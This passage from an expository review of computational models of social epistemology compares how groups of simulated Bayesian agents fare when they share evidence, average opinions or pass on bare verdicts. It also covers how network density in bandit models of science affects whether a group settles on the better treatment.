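*w* = *m* × *d*, up to a maximum of 1

where *d* is the difference between the two agents' beliefs and *m* sets how quickly trust declines. Let *m* be 2, and suppose that a sceptic with a belief of 0.3 hears a result with a likelihood ratio of 4. At face value, it should raise the sceptic's belief to 0.63. If the result comes from a colleague at 0.6, the sceptic moves only to 0.43. If it comes from a colleague at 0.9, the sceptic doesn't move at all.

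A group can therefore split permanently even though everyone shares all their data honestly. Believers keep testing B and become nearly certain that it is better. Sceptics never test B themselves, and those whose beliefs are then more than 1/*m* away from the believers' ignore the believers' results. At *m* = 2, these are the sceptics with beliefs below 0.5, and at *m* = 1.5, those below about 0.33. If *m* is 1 or less, sceptics always give the believers' results at least a little weight, so a steady supply of evidence can still persuade them.

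The order of reports matters under this rule too. A discouraging result can move an agent's belief so far from an optimistic colleague's that the agent ignores the colleague's next, encouraging result. If the encouraging result had come first, the agent would have taken it into account.

Weatherall (2025) argues that this distrust is reasonable and common in science, because researchers who are confident in their own judgement tend to doubt colleagues whose views are far from theirs. But in this model everyone's data are equally good, so the distrust is always a mistake. It might help a community that contains careless researchers or propagandists, if they are the ones who hold the unusual views.

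Ignoring some evidence can help a group of honest agents. Baccini and colleagues describe a bandit model by Gabriel and O'Connor in which agents sometimes ignore results that seem improbable to them. A moderate tendency to do this made a correct consensus more likely, because the group explored its options for longer. A strong tendency led more agents to settle on the worse option.

### Agreeing on the data but not on what they show

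In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis observed that far fewer women died of childbed fever when doctors washed their hands. He thought his figures were strong evidence for handwashing, but most of his colleagues thought they were weak evidence. Such a disagreement can persist even if everyone knows all the data and trusts whoever collected them.

Suppose that a test gives a positive result 50% of the time if a hypothesis is true and 60% of the time if it is false. All scientists know the 60% figure, but they differ on the other one. A scientist who thinks it is *q* updates on *n* results, *k* of them positive, as follows:

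odds after the results = odds before × (*q*/0.6)ᵏ × ((1 − *q*)/0.4)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The hypothesis is in fact true, and half of the results are positive. Scientists who start out undecided then reach these beliefs:

| Assumed chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true | Belief after 10 results | Belief after 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 35% | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 42.5% (the average of the two) | 0.52 | 0.71 |

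The first two scientists hardly disagree after 10 results, but after 100 each is fairly confident that the other is wrong. Suppose they compare assumptions only with colleagues whose beliefs are within 0.3 of their own. After 10 results they will talk, and if they settle on the average of 42.5%, further data will lead both towards the truth. If the first experiment has 100 results, they will never compare assumptions because their beliefs will already be too far apart.

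Simulations with 50 scientists show the same pattern. The scientists see every result, and after each experiment they average their assumptions with those of colleagues who are close enough in both belief and assumption. When the largest difference in assumptions they would tolerate was between 20 and 40 percentage points, larger experiments made it much less likely that everyone would accept the true hypothesis. The biggest drop came between 5 and 25 results per experiment. If scientists were much less tolerant, they rarely learned from each other, whatever the size of the experiment. If they were much more tolerant, those whose assumptions were too high and those whose assumptions were too low corrected each other. This correction works because the starting assumptions are scattered around the true value, so it wouldn't help a field in which everyone makes the same mistake.

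Small experiments have drawbacks too, because they take longer to settle the question and occasionally lead the whole group to reject the true hypothesis. Weatherall and colleagues' advice to fund a few large studies is still a good defence against propagandists, but the policy makers in their model all agree on what a result means. Where scientists disagree, it would help if they discussed how to interpret a large study before its results come out.

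People can also respond differently to the same argument because they hold different beliefs about its premises. Kopecky (2022), in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, models arguments as premises that lead to a conclusion. An agent that accepts all the premises but not the conclusion must change its position, and it does so as little as possible. One agent may therefore accept the conclusion while another gives up a premise. Introducing arguments increased polarization even though all agents were equally likely to talk to each other. Arguments that started from premises the listener already accepted were more likely to keep polarization low than those that started from the speaker's. In groups that began perfectly split, only arguments that started from the listener's premises reduced the division.

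### Which failures more sharing can repair

One way to separate these problems is to imagine giving every agent all the evidence at once. Impact sharers who lack some items would immediately adopt the optimal posterior. In the line of four, for example, agent 1's belief would drop from 0.96 to 0.53.

Forgetful agents would benefit from shared evidence only while they remembered it. Agents who preferentially keep reasons for their own side would soon discard much of what they had received. Forgetful agents need a shared written record, and they have to base their beliefs on all of it, not just on what they remember. The record could also preserve arguments that would otherwise be lost, but only if someone writes them down before everyone forgets them.

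O'Connor and Weatherall's sceptics already receive every result, so sending the results again would not sway those who ignore the source. Running their own trials could help, since agents in this model take their own results at face value. A go-between with an intermediate credence might also help, because at *m* = 2 a sceptic with credence 0.2 ignores a colleague at 0.95 but gives some weight to one at 0.6.

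More evidence can widen the disagreement between agents who misread it, as it does for the two scientists with 100 results. They have to explain to each other why they read the data as they do, preferably before their beliefs differ so much that they stop listening.

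## What changes when agents pass on opinions instead of evidence?

Suppose three undecided agents each find a different, independent item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each now has a belief of 0.8. If they tell each other only their beliefs and take the average, they all stay at 0.8. If they share the items instead, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and all three reach 0.985.

Now suppose that two agents have learned the same item. Each again has a belief of 0.8, and this time 0.8 is also the right belief for a listener, because the agents have only one item between them. A listener who treats their opinions as independent evidence counts that item twice, multiplying odds of 4 by odds of 4 and arriving at a belief of 0.941.

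A listener who hears only that everyone's degree of belief is 0.8 can't tell how much of their evidence overlaps. NormAN's agents avoid this problem by passing on the items of evidence themselves and recognising any they already hold. In many other models agents pass on opinions, and they can go wrong in how they combine them. Agents who average opinions respond as if everyone had the same evidence, while agents who count each opinion as new evidence respond as if nobody's evidence overlapped.

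### Averaging noisy estimates

Under DeGroot's averaging rule, an agent's new belief is

new belief of *i* = Σ *wᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*

where *pⱼ* is the belief of agent *j*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight that agent *i* gives it, and the weights add up to 1. Agents on a connected network who keep doing this normally converge on a weighted mean of their starting beliefs. Well-connected agents count for more in that mean. In a star of five agents who give themselves and each neighbour equal weight, the agent in the centre counts two and a half times as much as any of the others, however little it knows.

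The Diversity Prediction Theorem explains why averaging helps. For *n* estimates *xᵢ* of a true value *θ*, with a mean of *x̄*,

(*x̄* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

The last term is the variance of the estimates. If three thermometers read 18, 20 and 25 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, their average squared error is 9.67 and their variance is 8.67, so the squared error of their mean is 9.67 - 8.67 = 1.

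The theorem holds for any set of numbers, so the mean never does worse than the individuals do on average. How much averaging helps depends on why the estimates differ. If ten thermometers are each typically off by 2 degrees, and their errors are independent, their mean is typically off by about 0.6 degrees. But if three agents each believe 0.8 for different reasons, their estimates have zero variance and averaging gains them nothing, although sharing their evidence would raise their belief to 0.985.

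Communication can spoil an average by making people's errors alike. In *Opinion Averaging versus Argument Exchange*, Hahn and colleagues discuss a formula for this that Hogarth published in 1978. Suppose that *k* people each make estimates on many questions. If *r* is the average correlation between a person's estimates and the truth, and *s* is the average correlation between two people's estimates, then

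correlation between the group's mean and the truth = √*k* × *r* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*s*)

With ten people, *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.25, this gives 0.88. If discussion raises *s* to 0.6 without making anyone more accurate, the result drops to 0.63. Discussion would have to raise *r* to 0.70 to make up for the loss. Sharing evidence may well achieve that, since it gives people new information.

### Averaging separate items of evidence

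Hahn and colleagues tested averaging by giving each NormAN agent a clone with the same starting belief. The original agents shared random items of evidence, while each clone repeatedly averaged its belief with its neighbours'. In one run, the evidence as a whole supported a belief of 0.965. After ten rounds, the agents who shared evidence had beliefs clustered around that value. The clones' mean belief was 0.64, and none of their beliefs fell within the evidence sharers' range.

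To find out how often this happens, they generated 800 sets of evidence in a world called Big Net. It has nine possible items of evidence, of which three support the hypothesis when true, three are neutral and three count equally strongly against it. Agents started with one, three, five or seven items each. The optimal posterior often lay outside the range of the agents' starting beliefs, so averaging could not reach it. Giving the agents more evidence at the start brought their average closer to the optimal posterior but also made their beliefs more alike, so averaging helped less.

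Averaging would be nearly right if the arguments on each side roughly cancelled out. Hahn and colleagues point out that this is unusual for questions of fact. If it is raining outside, for example, there is very probably more evidence for rain than against it.

In a small example of what the group loses, three undecided agents each run an independent test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 1/4.

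| Positive results out of three | Average belief | Belief after sharing results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.015 |

The expected Brier score is 0.16 for an agent alone, 0.12 for the average of the agents' opinions, and 0.085 for agents who share their results. Averaging therefore achieves about half of the possible improvement.

Newer models partly avoid this problem. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* describes agents who combine their neighbours' beliefs by a log-linear rule and then update on new evidence of their own. The rule in effect averages the logarithms of the neighbours' odds. The agents' confidence can grow without limit, but slowly. If three such agents give each other equal weight and each find one item with a ratio of 4 in every round, their odds after three rounds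 are 64 to 1, although the nine items they have found together support odds of 262,144 to 1.

### Groups that grow more extreme

In every row of the table of test results, sharing moves the group further in the direction it already leaned. Psychologists have observed this shift for six decades in mock juries, citizens' debates and laboratory groups, though not in every discussion. It puzzled them at first because they expected discussion to bring up arguments on both sides. Burnstein and Vinokur proposed that a group leans one way because its members know more or stronger arguments for that side, and that members then share those arguments with each other.

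Assaad and colleagues reproduced the shift in NormAN. They ran 800 discussions in Big Net, with groups of 10 to 500 agents who each started with one item of evidence and shared items at random for 25 rounds. Most groups moved further in the direction they initially leaned, whether towards the hypothesis or against it. The shift was sharper in larger groups, where the evidence entered the discussion sooner, and weaker on small-world networks, where it spread more slowly. The same pattern appeared in the chest clinic.

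In NormAN, the shift occurs because evidence points towards the truth on average, so the items the agents start with and those they have yet to hear tend to favour the same side. But a group's initial leaning can mislead when several agents hold the same item. Suppose six agents know the same favourable item, with a ratio of 4, and two others each know a different unfavourable item, with a ratio of 1/4. Their average belief is 0.65, but the three items together support a belief of only 0.2.

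The shift is predictable only to someone who can see all three beliefs at once, because a Bayesian agent can't expect its own belief to move in a particular direction. For example, a tester with a positive result and a belief of 0.8 has a 52% chance of ending at 0.985, a 32% chance of staying at 0.8 and a 16% chance of dropping to 0.2. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is exactly 0.8.

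Agents who count each other's opinions as evidence can end up with beliefs more extreme than any of them started with. This can't happen if they only average their opinions, because an average lies between the lowest and the highest. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, found that like-minded agents who exchange verdicts become more extreme, and that their growing trust in each other speeds up the process. A group that has grown more confident after talking may therefore have pooled its evidence or counted the same evidence several times.

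### Trusting a bare verdict

Olsson's agents exchange testimony: they report what they believe without the evidence behind it. If the threshold of assertion is 0.9, for example, an agent may say "true" once its degree of belief reaches 0.9 and "false" once it falls to 0.1. Between the two it stays silent. Agents can also investigate for themselves, but their results are right only some of the time.

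A listener has to decide how much a verdict is worth. If *c* is the listener's belief and *t* is how reliable it expects the speaker to be, then

belief after hearing "true" = *c* × *t* / [*c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*)]

A verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of *t* / (1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.5 it gives the listener no information, and below 0.5 the listener treats a verdict of "true" as evidence that the claim is false.

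The listener also revises its trust, by asking how plausible the verdict was. Suppose it considers every reliability from 0 to 1 possible, with higher ones proportionally more likely, so that *t* starts at 0.67. One message of "true" then has these effects:

| Belief before | Belief after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

A listener who doubts a claim moves towards the view of a speaker who asserts it, but trusts the speaker less. If the listener is almost certain that the claim is false, two such messages lower its trust in the speaker to about 0.4, and a third makes it slightly more certain that the claim is false. Olsson notes that agents can also lose trust in their own investigations. An agent whose methods are perfect may conclude that they are misleading if it initially doubts the claim and has little firm trust in those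 methods.

Judging a source by whether one already agrees with it can be reasonable when nobody can check the source's record, because the plausibility of what it says is then some of the little evidence available. But if the listener's own belief is wrong, the listener will put less trust in the sources that could correct it.

Olsson's agents also treat their sources as independent. Olsson suggests reading each message as a new argument, which makes this assumption more reasonable. The assumption is poor for bare verdicts, because two speakers may have the same evidence, or one may have heard the verdict from the other. A speaker may also repeat itself without having learned anything new. At a fixed trust of 0.66, hearing the same speaker say "true" ten times raises an undecided listener's belief to 0.999.

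### How sure should a speaker be?

A high threshold keeps weakly supported verdicts out of the discussion, but it also gives agents less information. In *Norms of Assertion and Communication in Social Networks*, Olsson and Vallinder (2013) looked for the threshold that most increased agents' average belief in the truth. They simulated 1,000 groups of 2 to 20 agents for each setting. The agents' own investigations were right about 60% of the time, and their starting beliefs were random.

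The best threshold was about 0.92 when the agents had 10 rounds and about 0.99 when they had 100, and it approached 1 as the number of rounds grew. Olsson and Vallinder suggest that agents with little time have few results of their own, so they need to listen to others even though others' verdicts are less reliable. With more time, agents can rely on their own investigations and should listen only to speakers who are nearly certain.

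The random starting beliefs probably favour high thresholds. An agent that starts at 0.95 by chance can speak as freely as one that reached 0.95 through evidence. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 80% of agents can give a verdict before they have learned anything when the threshold is 0.6, compared with 16% at 0.92 and 2% at 0.99. A high threshold therefore works partly by silencing agents with strong opinions and no evidence. NormAN's conviction threshold does this more directly, because it measures how far an agent has moved from its prior.

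When Olsson and Vallinder varied the other settings one at a time over 100 rounds, the best threshold usually stayed near 0.99. A lower threshold was better if everyone already leaned towards the truth, with a belief of about 0.7, because most verdicts were then true. A threshold of 1 was best if agents distrusted each other so much that they took true verdicts as evidence of falsehood. Groups did best at a threshold of 0.6 when agents rarely spoke, but at 0.99 agents could speak more often without harm. More links also helped at 0.99, although Angere and Olsson found that dense networks often hurt groups in this kind of model.

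### Fixed and updated trust

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, tested whether agents benefit from updating their trust in sources. Some agents updated it, from the starting point in the table of trust above. The others assumed throughout that every source was right 66% of the time. Each agent had a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but talked to nobody, so any difference between the two had to come from communication.

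The simulations ran for 50 rounds on small-world networks of 30, 60 or 90 agents. In each round, an agent had a 10% chance of receiving a result, which was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. Agents whose belief passed 0.8 in either direction had a 25% chance of speaking.

Agents that updated their trust in others were about as accurate as agents that did not. Communication made beliefs more accurate when results were reliable and less accurate when they were not. Both communication and updated trust increased polarization, and together they increased it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Polarization was also higher in larger networks.

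Groups of communicating agents with fixed trust also polarized. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* attributes polarization in Olsson's model to agents updating their trust and allowing that a source may be systematically biased. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents with fixed trust do neither. They can still end up in neighbourhoods where everyone repeats the same verdict, and the repetition outweighs contrary evidence from the world.

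The effect of network size on polarization is less certain. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow counted a group as polarized if at least one agent was above 0.999 and at least one below 0.001, which is more likely in a larger group. They reply that polarization did not increase with group size among the shadows with fixed trust. But those shadows received only about five results each and needed at least eleven more on one side than the other to pass 0.999, so they could hardly ever have polarized in a group of any size. A second measure, the widest gap between neighbouring beliefs, showed the same pattern, and it is better evidence because extra agents tend to fill gaps rather than widen them.

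### Four versions of the same group

The models so far differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad therefore ran four versions of the same group side by side. Ten agents each drew one test result per round for 100 rounds. The hypothesis was always true, everyone started at 0.5, and the results were identical in all four versions. Only the communication differed:

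| Version | What an agent does with its neighbours |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing |
| Evidence | Passes on its latest result, which they add to their own |
| Averaging | Sets its belief halfway between what its own results support and its neighbours' mean belief |
| Testimony | Reports "true" if its belief is above 0.5 and "false" if below, and they count the report as one more test result |

Assaad varied how often a result was right, from 51% to 90%, gave agents between two and eight neighbours, and ran each condition 400 times.

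When agents interpreted their results correctly, sharing evidence worked best, followed by averaging opinions and then sharing nothing. Evidence sharing would be expected to do well, because an agent with four neighbours sees 500 results instead of 100. If 55% of results point to the correct answer, 100 typical results support a belief of 0.88 in that answer, and 500 support a belief above 0.9999. Averaging held agents back from extreme beliefs, but it also limited the error of agents whose results were misleading by chance.

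Assaad then made the agents biased. Each agent multiplied the likelihood ratio of every result by *e*ᵟ, with its own δ drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1. When the evidence was weak (no more than about 60% of results were right), averaging was now best, and sharing evidence was worse than sharing nothing.

The arithmetic of the bias explains why. If *f* is the share of results that are right, each result changes the logarithm of an agent's odds by an average of

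(2*f* − 1) × ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] + δ

If this is negative, the agent drifts towards the wrong answer, and more evidence makes it drift faster. About 40% of agents have a strong enough bias for this to happen at *f* = 0.55, about 9% at 0.6, and none above 0.61. When δ = −0.05 and *f* = 0.55, an agent's credence in the correct answer typically falls to about 0.05 if it uses only its own results, and to less than one in a million if it also uses the results of four neighbours.

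This bias pushes an agent's belief the same way whatever the result, so even a completely uninformative test would change that belief. Agents who exaggerated or understated the strength of all evidence would still drift towards the truth, and more evidence would still help them in the long run. The case against sharing evidence therefore applies to people who consistently interpret evidence in favour of one side.

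Averaging does well here partly because it makes agents hedge. Suppose that in the long run 60% of agents are certain of the truth and 40% are certain of the opposite. Their average Brier score is 0.40. If each moves halfway to the group's mean of 0.6, the score improves to 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get if they all stayed undecided. The improvement also depends on the biases pointing in different directions, because averaging would preserve a mistake that everyone shared.

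Testimony was the worst of the four. Even with unbiased agents, it often made the whole group certain that the true hypothesis was false, including in cases where the same agents would have found the truth without communicating. A few misleading early results led some agents to report "false", which persuaded their neighbours to do the same. Later correct results were outweighed by the repeated reports.

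### Is the testimony rule a fair test?

Assaad calls the rule a simplified version of Olsson's. Agents give a verdict as soon as they lean even slightly either way, listeners count every report in every round as new evidence, and trust never changes. Any of these simplifications may be causing the damage.

The case is easiest to work out on a complete network, which is slightly denser than any Assaad used. In the first round, each of the ten agents reports the result it has just drawn, so every agent counts all ten results and sides with the majority. After that, each agent hears nine identical reports per round and draws only one new result, which can never outweigh them. If the first ten results split evenly, everyone returns to 0.5 and the outcome depends on the next round.

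| Share of results that are right | Chance that an agent leans the wrong way after 100 results of its own | Chance that testimony locks the whole group into the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 13% | 34% |
| 60% | 2% | 21% |
| 70% | Practically 0 | 5% |

The group draws 1,000 results in total, but its verdict usually depends on the first ten. The first round is less decisive on sparser networks. Even there, the group can't recover once all ten agents are on the wrong side, because even an agent with two neighbours hears two wrong reports for each new result.

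A higher threshold would help at the start. If 60% of results are right and agents speak only when their belief is above 0.8 or below 0.2, an agent needs four more results on one side than on the other before it speaks, and its first report is right 84% of the time instead of 60%. But if the first speakers are wrong, their repeated reports still build up. Updating trust probably wouldn't break the deadlock, because agents who agree hear what they expect from each other and so trust each other more.

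Agents could break a wrong consensus if they counted each neighbour's opinion only once and replaced it when the neighbour changed its mind. Nine wrong reports would then weigh as much as nine results. If 60% of results are right, an agent gains one net correct result every five rounds, so its own evidence would typically outweigh the reports after about 45 rounds. The agent would then start to report the truth.

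Assaad concludes that yes-or-no statements are too coarse for good scientific communication, and that people should disclose their full degree of belief or their evidence. The comparison doesn't establish this, though it may be true, because the testimony and averaging versions differ in two ways. Averaging agents share exact beliefs, and they replace last round's opinions with this round's instead of adding them up. If agents multiplied exact beliefs together every round, as if each were new evidence, their beliefs would also move away from what the evidence supports. The damage seems to come mainly from counting old opinions again, so a version of testimony that avoids this would make a fairer comparison.

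Opinions can also give listeners information they have no other way to get. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026), some agents could see only weak evidence of a change that favoured the oxygen theory. This group's average probability for the oxygen theory approached 1 within the simulated period only when agents told each other how much support each theory had accumulated. When agents also shared what they believed within each theory, the group came to favour the oxygen theory sooner and made better predictions, though agents who could see everything predicted slightly worse.

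### Compromise can change what scientists test

In Assaad's model, new evidence arrives regardless of what the agents believe, but real scientists' beliefs influence what they choose to test. Philosophers disagree about whether people who learn that an equally competent and well-informed colleague disagrees with them should conciliate, which means moving towards the colleague's view, or remain steadfast.

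Douven compared the two in 2010 with a version of Hegselmann and Krause's model. In each round, agents combined existing opinions with a noisy reading of the true value:

new opinion = α × average of own and similar opinions + (1 − α) × noisy reading

Steadfast agents averaged with nobody and had α = 0.5, while conciliatory agents listened to others and had α = 0.9. The steadfast agents got fairly close to the truth quickly, and the conciliatory agents got closer but took longer. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on α and that nothing in the debate about disagreement justifies these values.

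A quick calculation supports them. If a steadfast agent, which listens to nobody, also uses α = 0.9, its typical long-run error falls by 60% because it now smooths out the noise in its own readings. It also changes its opinion more slowly, with 59% of its starting opinion left after five rounds instead of 3%. Much of the effect attributed to conciliating therefore comes from changing one's mind slowly.

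Justin and colleagues built a bandit model in which groups of 3 to 12 scientists compare two treatments that succeed 50.1% and 50.0% of the time. In each round, a scientist tests one treatment 1,000 times and shares the data with everyone. Conciliatory scientists then average their estimate of each treatment with other scientists' estimates. Steadfast scientists use the shared data but ignore other scientists' estimates.

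When scientists always tested the treatment they currently favoured, conciliatory groups settled on the better one significantly less often. The treatments are so similar that early results are mostly noise. Even with 10,000 trials of one treatment, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, five times the difference between the two. When early data favour the worse treatment, conciliatory scientists switch to it together, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. A milder form of conciliation, in which scientists keep their estimates but hold them less firmly, also did harm, because the latest data then led everyone to the same conclusion.

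The harm disappeared when each scientist had a 0.5% chance per round of testing the other treatment. In a group of ten, this adds up to about 500,000 extra trials over the 10,000 rounds of a simulation, enough to bring the standard error down to 0.07 percentage points. Stubbornness about what to test also helped. When scientists switched only after the other treatment had looked better for 50 rounds, groups of ten chose correctly in 93.1% of runs if they conciliated and 95.7% if they didn't.

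Averaging hurts these scientists by making them all test the same thing. They lose no information, because they share all their data. Justin and colleagues point out that exploration isn't always possible, since a physics experiment may need enormous investment, and doctors may not be able to justify giving patients a treatment they think is much worse. Where exploration is possible, a scientist can accept a compromise about which treatment is probably better and still test the other one.

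## Can more connections make a group less accurate?

Extra links usually help agents who share evidence. In NormAN, extra links spread evidence faster under the random and recency rules and reduce the scatter in final beliefs under the impact rule. But in several situations they make a group less accurate, even though every agent is honest.

### Testing only what looks best

The best-known case comes from the two-armed bandit model, named after slot machines. A gambler faces two machines and can find out how well one pays only by playing it. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, uses Bala and Goyal's version of the model to represent scientists who compare two treatments. As in Weatherall and colleagues' model of the tobacco industry, agents know that the old treatment succeeds half of the time, but not whether the new one's success rate is 0.5 + ε or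 0.5 − ε. A run goes like this:

1. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
2. An agent whose belief is above 0.5 tries the new treatment on *n* patients. The others use the old one, which teaches them nothing new.
3. Each agent sees all of its own results and all of its neighbours' results.
4. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
5. The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 until they all use the old treatment, or until they all believe in the new one with a probability above 0.9999.

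If the new treatment has had *s* successes and *f* failures among the patients an agent knows about, then

odds after the results = odds before × [(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε)]ˢ⁻ᶠ

Zollman set ε to 0.001 and *n* to 1,000, and made the new treatment better. A study of 1,000 patients then has two more successes than failures on average, but chance typically shifts this difference by about 32. About one study in six has 485 successes or fewer. Exactly 485 successes would lower an agent's belief from 0.51 to 0.48, and the agent would stop testing.

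If all the agents stop testing the new treatment, they get no more evidence about it and never return to it, even if it is better. The opposite mistake can't last, because agents who wrongly prefer the new treatment keep testing it until the results change their minds.

### Four researchers give up too soon

Zollman illustrates the problem with four researchers who all see each other's results. Two of them, C and D, think the new treatment is probably better, so they test it. It is better, but each gets a discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.6 if the treatment is worse and 0.4 if it is better.

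| Researcher | Belief at the start | Belief after seeing both results | Belief after seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

After seeing both results, all four prefer the old treatment and nobody tests the new one again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Nobody has hidden anything or reasoned badly. But if D hadn't heard about C's result, D would have run another study, which might have corrected the error.

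Suppose every later study is as informative as these two, and so has a 60% chance of being encouraging. A researcher who gives up once discouraging results outnumber encouraging ones by *m* then has a (2/3)ᵐ chance of eventually giving up. Here *m* is one for C and two for D. When all four share everything, the group fails once D gives up, which happens in 44% of cases. If C and D worked in isolation, testing would end only if both gave up, which has a probability of 2/3 × 4/9, or 30%. But A and B would then never hear that the new treatment works. A sparse network is a compromise, in which news travels slowly enough for some agents to keep testing after others have had bad luck.

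A group can go wrong in this way only if its agents' beliefs determine what evidence they get. Suppose all four researchers received a new result on the treatment in every round, whatever they believed. If they kept sharing, even A would typically be at 0.85 after ten more rounds, compared with 0.33 if each researcher saw only their own new results. Agents in NormAN and in Assaad's four versions of the same group can't fail in this way, because their beliefs don't affect which evidence they find.

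### Sparse networks are slower and more reliable

Zollman compared three networks of up to about ten agents, with 10,000 runs for each. In the ring, each agent has two neighbours. The wheel is a ring in which one agent is also linked to everyone else, and in the complete network every agent is linked to every other. Agents in the ring found the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. Agents in the complete network were the fastest, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the ring.

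The wheel tests an idea from Bala and Goyal, who proved that agents on an infinitely long line always learn the truth, but may fail to if they can all see the results of a small "royal family". The family's special position may not be the cause, because the complete network did worse than the wheel even though nobody in it has a special position.

Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six agents. With six agents, the success rate varied from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from a few hundred rounds to over a thousand. Density, the share of possible links that exist, predicted success better than any other common measure of the network. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference. Four of the five most reliable networks were so sparse that removing any link would have split the network into two unconnected parts.

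Agents in dense networks stopped testing the new treatment for two reasons. When results were disappointing, about four times as many agents switched to the old treatment in the complete six-agent network as in the most reliable one. When only one agent was still testing, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no testers in the next round, because its agents' beliefs were closer to 0.5 and less evidence was needed to change their choice of treatment.

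No network can prevent every failure, because if all the agents start below 0.5, none of them ever tests the new treatment. This happens in one run out of 64 with six agents, and in one out of eight with three.

In 2010 Zollman published a more general version, in which agents can learn about both options and consider any success rate from 0 to 1. The ranking of networks stayed the same, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) explain in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*. In this version, strong initial opinions can also protect a group, because agents who are slow to change their minds keep testing different options for longer. This diversity of opinion helps when it is temporary. Very stubborn agents on a sparse network may still disagree after 10,000 rounds, and with such agents the complete network did best.

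### The effect needs a hard problem

Zollman originally thought the ranking of the three networks held at every setting of the model. Rosenstock and colleagues reran it with success rates for the new treatment from 0.501 to 0.7, studies of 1 to 6,000 patients, and groups of 4 to 100 agents. They compared the ring with the complete network, running each combination at least 10,000 times.

With ten agents and 1,000 patients per study, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points at a success rate of 0.51, and it was zero from 0.525 upwards. A rough calculation of how often the data mislead shows why:

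| Success rate of the new treatment | Chance that one study has more failures than successes | Same chance for five studies combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | 44% |
| 0.51 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.02% |

When the better option's success rate is 0.501, combining five studies barely makes the data more reliable, so a complete network exposes everyone to the same misleading results. At 0.525, five combined studies are almost never wrong, so limiting connections offers little protection.

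The advantage also shrank with larger studies and larger groups. With 100 agents and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few communities would wait nearly 100 times as long to remove an error rate of less than 1%.

Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more accurate than the ring in Zollman's models, so the ring may always be more accurate, though sometimes by too little to detect. The complete network can do better if agents explore, meaning that they sometimes try the option that currently looks worse. In a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman with eight agents, the ring did better when agents explored 5% of the time, and the complete network did better at 35%. These differences also shrank as the better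 option became easier to recognise.

The practical case for cutting links is therefore weak. As Rosenstock and colleagues point out, researchers would see less data in exactly the situations where data are scarce. They suggest that scientists instead keep testing both options, or require more data before settling a question. Both measures keep research going without hiding results. The bandit simulations by Justin and colleagues support the first suggestion, since occasional tests of the other treatment removed the harm from compromise.

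Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that the benefit of diversity depends on how hard the problem is. But he points out that agents who decide for themselves may explore too little, because an agent who tests an option that looks worse risks a worse result itself, while the whole group benefits. Limiting links avoids this difficulty because agents can keep testing whatever they think is best, but it also delays agreement. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the problem.

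Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared the number of links with other influences, including community size and the strength of members' initial beliefs. They found that cutting links is only one way to stop a group from settling too early, and that gains in accuracy often take a lot of resources.

The effect of connections also depends on how agents learn from each other. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes simulations of groups searching for good solutions. Well-connected groups did better when members adopted the solution that most others proposed, while sparser groups did better when members copied whoever had done best. When members of a well-connected group copy the best performer, the group quickly settles on one solution, much as it does when agents share results in the bandit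 model.

### Verdicts that come back as new evidence

In testimony models, extra links can make a group less accurate even if new evidence keeps arriving, because each link brings more repeated verdicts that listeners count as new evidence.

Suppose agents A, B and C are undecided and treat any verdict as 66% reliable. A runs a test and tells the other two that a claim is true, which raises their beliefs to 0.66. If B and C are linked, each then tells the other the same thing, and their beliefs rise to 0.79, even though the group still has only A's one result. Without that link, their beliefs would stay at 0.66 until A spoke again or they found evidence themselves.

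When two of an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours, the three form a triangle, a pattern network researchers call clustering. Hahn, Hansen and Olsson (2020), in *Truth tracking performance of social networks*, measured its effect in simulations where initially undecided agents consult outside sources, talk to each other and adjust their trust. Differences in connectivity and clustering accounted for 96% of the variation in performance between networks, and groups with more of either did worse. The two measures therefore predict very well which network will do better, but the differences in accuracy could still be small.

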